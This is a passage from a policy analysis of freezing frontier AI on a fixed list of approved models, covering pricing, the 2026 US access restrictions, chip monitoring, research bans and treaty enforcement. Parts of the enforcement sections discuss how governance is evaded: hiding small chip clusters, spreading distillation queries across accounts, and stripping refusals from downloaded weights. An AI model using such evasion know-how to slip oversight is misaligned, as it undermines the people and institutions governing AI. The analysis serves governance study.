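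In its analysis of the compute crunch, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones, which soon catch up with today's best. Under a closed list, they could still move to the small models on it, but those would never catch up. A teacher who wanted better answers would have to pay for a larger model or more computation per question, competing with software companies that can afford far more. Ord notes that OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference.

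### Competition in three cases

The owners of listed models would face no new entrants. Other companies could still host models, but only those they may legally run, and most of the best ones belong to competitors. The effect on prices would depend on what else is on the list.

Suppose a customer would pay up to $40 for a million tokens from model A, and any model costs $5 per million tokens to run. The customer will choose A as long as no alternative is a better bargain, so:

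Highest price for A = value of A − (value of the best alternative − price of that alternative)

These figures are invented. They show how much A's owner could charge in each case. The case with close rivals has two rows, one for each way the rivals might behave.

| What else is on the list | Value of the best alternative | Its price | Highest price for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only much weaker models | $15 | $5 | $30 |
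| Close rivals that undercut each other | $38 | $5 | $7 |
| Close rivals that keep prices high | $38 | $25 | $27 |
| A strong open-weight model | $30 | $5 | $15 |

If A dominates the list, its owner can charge six times the running cost, and no newcomer can force the price down. This is worse than an ordinary lead, which usually lasts only a few months in this industry, because whatever lead A had on the closing date would last until the freeze ended.

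A list drawn up in late 2026 would probably include several closely competing models from only a few owners. A headline in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* put the two leading companies' share of AI start-up revenue at 89%, a figure that leaves out established companies such as Google. Competition between close rivals can push prices very low, but rivals can also learn not to undercut each other. A closed list makes that easier because the same few owners compete year after year, their models do not change, and high profits do not attract new competitors. Idle chips would make it harder, since an owner with thousands of them could earn a lot by cutting its price. High prices therefore seem more likely when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful.

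A strong open-weight model is the best protection for customers, because any host with chips can offer it. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens on its developer's own service, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that the Kimi price is close to cost while OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) thinks fierce competition from open models is already holding AI prices below what the technology is worth to customers.

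According to *The Epoch Brief*, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. Owners of leading models can charge only so much when a free model with similar abilities will soon arrive. A freeze would stop the open models from catching up. It would also push customers to use more computation per answer, which Ord argues makes open-weight models less attractive because users still have to pay for the computation. An American authority might leave the strongest open models off the list because they are Chinese. The table's last row would then no longer apply, and A's owner could raise its price.

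The same conditions determine who benefits when companies stop paying for training. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. With the same revenue but without the $4.1 billion it spent on training, it would have lost $1.1 billion. Companies with closely competing models would have to pass much of that kind of saving on to customers, but the owner of a dominant model could keep it.

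### Old power plants and China's register

American air-pollution law shows how long an exemption for existing plants can last. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict emission standards for new power plants but largely spared those already running. Major changes to an old plant could bring it under the new standards, so owners had a reason to keep old plants running without upgrading them. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that generating units in service since 1978 or earlier had supplied 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010, but had produced 75% of the sulphur dioxide and 64% of the nitrogen oxides from fossil-fuel units.

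The exemption explains only part of that gap, because the old units burned mostly coal and many of the newer ones burned gas. In a 1993 study of 44 electric utilities, the economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants had delayed the replacement of old ones but had little effect on emissions.

A strict whitelist would create a similar incentive. If the owner of model A retrained it to be safer, the model would lose its place on the list, so the owner would leave it alone. A whitelist would also protect owners more than the Clean Air Act did, since the Act let anyone build a new plant that met the standard. But the comparison is little help in judging whether old models are the right ones to keep, because new power plants were clearly cleaner, whereas supporters of a freeze expect new models to be more dangerous.

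China controls the deployment of AI services but keeps its list open. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so the register did not protect early entrants from newcomers. If the regulator had closed the register at the end of 2023, those 238 services could not have launched lawfully. The count overstates the number of competing models, because several services may use the same one.

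The Chinese register also did not stop frontier development. The rules set some conditions for training data, but a company may train a model without registering it, and developers that do not offer their model to the public are exempt. Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 under this system, and the model came close to the American frontier. A register of this kind would therefore do little to freeze development unless the government also closed it to new models and banned training.

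### The American access restrictions of 2026

The closest thing to an American test came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new model releases.

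On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News called an 18-day standoff (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used the time to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

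OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day that the government partly restored Mythos, but only to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been prepared to stagger the release but had not expected such strict limits. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. A White House official later disputed this, saying that no such permission "is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

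The Anthropic order shows how suddenly a government can cut off supply. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, who lost access within hours. They could switch to a competitor's model or to Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. If a closed list had one dominant model, a similar order against that model would leave customers with much weaker alternatives, and no company could train a replacement. An authority could reduce the damage by giving notice before it removes a model, except in emergencies, and by keeping at least two strong models from different owners on the list.

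The evidence of favouritism is weaker. OpenAI did not name the approved organisations or say what kind they were, so outsiders could not check whether officials had favoured friends of the administration, but this does not prove that they did. A 13-day head start was also worth little to most companies. Under a freeze, a company with exclusive permission to host the best model could profit from it for years, and would have much more reason to lobby for that permission.

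Both episodes provide little evidence of how a freeze would affect investment, because companies kept training models throughout and expected to sell the restricted ones soon. The restrictions also applied to the newest models and left older ones on sale, so customers never had to rely on an ageing list.

### Remedies and their costs

A government could require the owner of a listed model to license it to other hosts. The hosts would then compete on price and speed even if one model dominated. The fee would be the hardest part to settle. One precedent for the fee is OpenAI's earlier arrangement for products that other companies ran and sold using its models. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded 20% of that revenue as its own and did not pay for the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

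A 20% fee would cut prices a good deal. If GPT-5.5 sells for $30 per million output tokens and half of that is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, it costs $15 to run. A host that paid 20% of its revenue to OpenAI would break even at $18.75. OpenAI would receive $3.75 of that instead of $15 in profit, so it would fight the rule. An American court might order the government to compensate it.

Licensing would also put copies of the weights in more places, where more people could steal them. Ord thinks stolen weights become less valuable as inference takes up more of the cost of using AI, because a thief still has to pay for the chips. This argument is weaker if the thief wants help with a single weapon or plans to start a banned training run from the weights. Every host would also need network taps, guards and a room for re-running requests. Small hosts might not be able to afford these, in which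 case licensing would mostly help the big cloud companies.

Price caps avoid the extra copies, but a cap fixed on the day the freeze began would soon be too high. If running costs fell by a factor of 1.8 in a year, the $15 cost would drop to about $8.30, and the owner's profit at a $30 price would rise from 50% to 72% of revenue. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, it dealt with a similar problem by requiring the company's regulated prices to fall by 3% a year after inflation. An AI cap would have to fall much faster, and the regulator would have to guess the rate.

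If the guess was too high, the cap would fall below running costs and companies would ration access. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours to cope with high demand. An owner could also keep to the cap by having the model do less reasoning on each request, which customers might not notice for months. The regulator would therefore have to check the quality of answers as well as their price.

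The most far-reaching option is open hosting, which would require owners to publish the weights of listed models and let any declared data centre run them without a fee. Prices would probably fall close to running costs. But publication cannot be undone, and anyone could then remove a model's refusals and run it on chips that inspectors never see. This is far too risky for the strongest models. Listing good models whose weights are already public makes more sense, because it adds competition without releasing new weights.

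These remedies help customers buy old models more cheaply but do not provide better ones. To allow some improvement, an authority could approve new models with a narrow purpose. A company might train a model that only reads medical scans, show that it cannot write software or hold a general conversation, and sell it to hospitals. The company would take some business from the owners of general models, and patients could benefit from the new model before the freeze ended. The authority could also limit training computation so that nobody could use the exemption to hide a frontier run.

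The boundary would be hard to hold, because a model that answers doctors' questions needs to understand ordinary language, and a company could keep widening a model's purpose from scans to diagnosis and then to medical research. Each application for approval would also require the kind of decision about an individual company that a fixed list was meant to avoid. Models that read images or predict the shapes of proteins are the easiest to approve, because testers can see that they do little else.

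Cheaper general models would benefit customers more but would also be riskier. An authority might allow a company to train a smaller version of model A, as Terra was of GPT-5.5, provided it was no more capable. That would allow much of the fall in prices that a freeze would otherwise prevent. But if the smaller model costs half as much to run, a user can give it twice as many attempts at a hard problem for the same money. Testers would therefore have to compare the two models at equal cost as well as on a single attempt. Even a model that passed both tests would let the same chips do twice as much AI research.

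## Enforcement outside monitored data centres, and how long a freeze could last

An authority can check models, set prices and grant exemptions only where operators have declared their chips. It has no such control over a hidden cluster, a data centre in a country that never joined, or a model that people downloaded before the freeze. A freeze could last for years only if these gaps stayed small.

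### How many chips governments could find

In AI 2040, the United States and China locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, even though each assumes that the other is hiding as many as it can. That figure is a forecast, as no government has attempted such a search. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Investigators would trace the other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

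Private researchers have found far less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 systems from public data and estimates that these are 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers. Governments should find a much larger share, because they can demand sales records and enter buildings.

Sales records are a poor guide to smuggled chips, though. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, but much smuggling goes undetected, so the median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. That is over 4% of the world's total in January 2026, almost three times the share that AI 2040 expects to stay hidden. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where Beijing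 could find them if it wanted to, but American investigators would need a way to confirm the count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects China to gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, which would help inspectors. It also expects China to conceal its strengths and weaknesses.

How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on how fast it can train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, calculates training times for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that would not have to be declared. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. MIRI assumes that training achieves half of that, so 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins.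 Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When MIRI expects governments to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

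Under this timetable, governments would have about as long to find a cluster of 1,000 chips or fewer as its owner would need to finish a banned run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so governments would have to locate them before the treaty took effect.

MIRI expects hidden clusters to become quite difficult to find below about 100 chips. Satellites and electricity records reveal large sites, and inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a data centre. To find small clusters, they would rely more on sales records, undercover purchases, repair shops and informers.

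A government that suspects a hidden site may request a challenge inspection, and the host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China must both approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher suggests that an international judge, whose appointment the host country has accepted, issue warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

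Even 1.5% of a large country's chips could train a powerful model. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% would be 30,000. At the speeds MIRI assumes, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^26 in 39 days. Yet *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a government hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself) and gain a decisive lead.

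Both could be true, because superintelligence would probably take many experiments and training runs. In one branch of the AI 2040 scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million. The decade would be shorter if better algorithms leaked to the project, which is one reason the plan has lawful developers rely more on extra chips than on new methods. MIRI worries about the absolute number of hidden chips, regardless of their share of the world total. The absolute number seems the better measure for a freeze, since no lawful developer would be moving ahead of the secret project.

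### Small sites, downloaded models and countries outside

A developer could try to link many small clusters over the internet. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used specialised AI chips. AI 2040 estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could use in secret.

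These figures are less reassuring for a strict freeze than for one aimed only at frontier training. If a frontier run takes 10^26 FLOP, then 0.1% of it is 10^23 FLOP, which is already MIRI's limit on further training of old models. Inspectors who found one site might also be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. One remedy is to make owners register clusters with large memory as well as fast ones.

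Searching for chips cannot fully control open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI 2040 would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not hunt for existing ones. A frozen list could take the same approach. Declared data centres would run only the open-weight models on the list, while people could still run any saved models on their own chips.

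Those people would not need many chips. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, and MIRI would let anyone keep 16 without declaring them. Such a cluster could serve only a few users, but that would be enough for a group doing banned research. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so the group would start close to the frontier.

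MIRI's proposal relies mainly on members refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. Members could also stop those countries from renting chips in member countries or using members' models. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. MIRI would therefore copy the arrangement that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

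### How better algorithms erode a fixed list

According to a 2024 study cited by MIRI, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 10^24 × 3^t FLOP at the start.

| Years into the freeze | Computation needed at the start to match a 10^24 run now | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 run from the start |
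|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3 days |

The models on the list would gradually stop being the best that anyone could easily build. Suppose model A took 10^26 FLOP to train and the law bans new runs above 10^24. Model A would start with a hundredfold advantage in computation, which would disappear in a little over four years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without exceeding the limit. The list would still keep the new model out of declared data centres, but somebody with undeclared chips could train and run it.

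The authority could keep lowering its limits. To hold capability steady for three years, it would have to cut the limit on training from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6, so anyone with a single H100 would have to declare it. At the same rate, the share of the world's phones and computers needed to match today's frontier would fall from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4%.

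This calculation probably overstates the danger if a freeze also slows research, though listed models could do some of the work of researchers who leave the field.

### Restricting research as well

To slow this erosion, MIRI proposes banning the most dangerous research. Scher's June 2026 paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban but does not settle which research the ban should cover.

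Tracking chips will not be enough to find the researchers. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations could be developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers need much bigger clusters to find out which ones still work at scale.

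If inspectors review the code of every training run on declared chips, a secret group cannot use those chips to scale up a new method without showing it to them. A group with enough hidden chips could avoid the review, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. These data centres would matter even more once AI could do the research, because the group would then need chips but hardly any human experts.

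The paper lists 28 possible measures. For secret projects, Scher expects most from whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He would offer informers asylum for their families, and perhaps money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Sting operations could catch people who offer chips or labour to a banned project. He also considers lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

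At companies that declare themselves, an AI system could search code and experiment records for banned work and report only possible violations to inspectors. Companies could register research plans in advance, and at least five employees from different divisions could sign a statement that no banned work was under way. Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvements. This would be simpler under a frozen list because a listed model should not improve, although a better scaffold could still raise its scores.

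Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a 27-fold gain that would otherwise take three years would take 30 years at the 10% level. The delay would probably be shorter, because the people who carried on would be the most determined and could use AI models to replace missing colleagues. Even so, a ban half as effective would extend a freeze by more than any likely improvement in finding small clusters.

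Checks on a data centre mostly affect its operator, but enforcement elsewhere would involve interviews, searches and software that monitors researchers at work. It would therefore burden individuals as well as AI development. Scher warns that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Training on a listed model's answers

Developers can also make progress by learning from the listed models. Suppose a customer buys answers from a listed model and uses them to train a new model on undeclared chips. Inspectors who re-run the requests will find nothing wrong, because the listed model did produce the answers.

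Governments are already in dispute over this kind of distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using answers to build competing models.

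An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A freeze would end the supply of stronger models to copy, which would slow secret projects a good deal if the official is right. If distillation is only one factor, such projects could keep improving without it after catching up with the approved models.

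Copying a model by training another one on its answers would be cheap. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would cost $300,000. Training a model with 30 billion weights on them would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 32 hours on 16 H100s. The copy would be weaker than GPT-5.5, but its owner could retrain it freely and remove its refusals.

A freeze could forbid customers to train other models on an approved model's answers and require companies to verify who their large customers are. Companies could also look for accounts that ask huge numbers of varied questions, though a careful buyer would spread the work across many accounts. These measures would probably stop the large-scale copying of 2026 more easily than a project that needed only a few billion tokens.

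### Penalties, from fines to force

A government can punish its own companies and researchers with fines and prison. MIRI's draft requires each country to set penalties severe enough to deter banned research, and cites the American law on atomic secrets, which provides for both. Losing the right to sell listed models would deter a large company but not a small group of researchers with $500,000 worth of chips, who would have more to fear from prison.

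Punishing another government is harder. Under the draft, a government accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Members may also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A government that does so must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

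The Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The draft gets around this by letting any member use force on its own judgement, subject to later review by the same Council. Small countries would have reason to take the threat of force seriously, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers. A government might also claim to have found a banned project as a pretext for an attack it already wanted to make.

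Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for the lifting of most UN sanctions, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

AI 2040 relies instead on mutually assured compute destruction, which either country could trigger if it accepted losing its own chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas warning of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as its rival's economy depending on them more than its own did.

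A country could also leave MIRI's treaty openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to comply. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries that could confiscate them, but does not include these in the draft.

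The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Limiting chips under a frozen whitelist could give similar warning only if nearly all of them were removed. At the chip speeds MIRI uses, about 3,200 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, and China has hundreds of times as many. If existing data centres stay in service, other governments might have only days or weeks to respond if a country openly broke the freeze.

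### Who may end the freeze, and on what test

MIRI's draft has no end date. The Executive Council can amend it only by consensus, so at first the United States and China would both have to agree to resume training. MIRI suggests waiting until alignment research has a long record of success, experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence, and there is an internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A conference every three years would review the treaty. The draft leaves a great deal to judgement because it does not specify how many years of success are enough or which experts have to agree.

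AI 2040 is vaguer about who decides. In its example, a Chinese company finds in 2031 that a model might be able to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critical essay objects that the plan has no "actual decision procedures" for disputes like this one. Governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling every dispute by a contest of strength, and the author doubts that either government would put its chips at its rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disagreements.

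In a reply to the essay, one of the plan's creators wrote that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. He may be right, but this does not address the difficulty of getting governments to sign. A frozen list partly avoids that problem because, by default, no new model goes into service unless the two sides agree. They would still have to agree on removing dangerous models, and either side could veto ending the freeze.

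*Introducing Plan A* argues that a freeze should not last much beyond a decade or two. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Cheaper training would eventually let anyone with a few scattered supercomputers train dangerous AI. A long delay would also postpone any help AI could give against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

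Domestic politics could end a freeze sooner. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the plan for imagining that an alarmed president could quickly commit the United States to a decade-long international regime. Any ten-year freeze would include at least two presidential elections, and a new president might not share the alarm. The United States signed a treaty of unlimited duration on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

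Governments might also abandon a freeze because they no longer believed it was working. MIRI accepts that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the treaty and building it themselves. They would have to choose with poor information about the secret project, and probably in a hurry.
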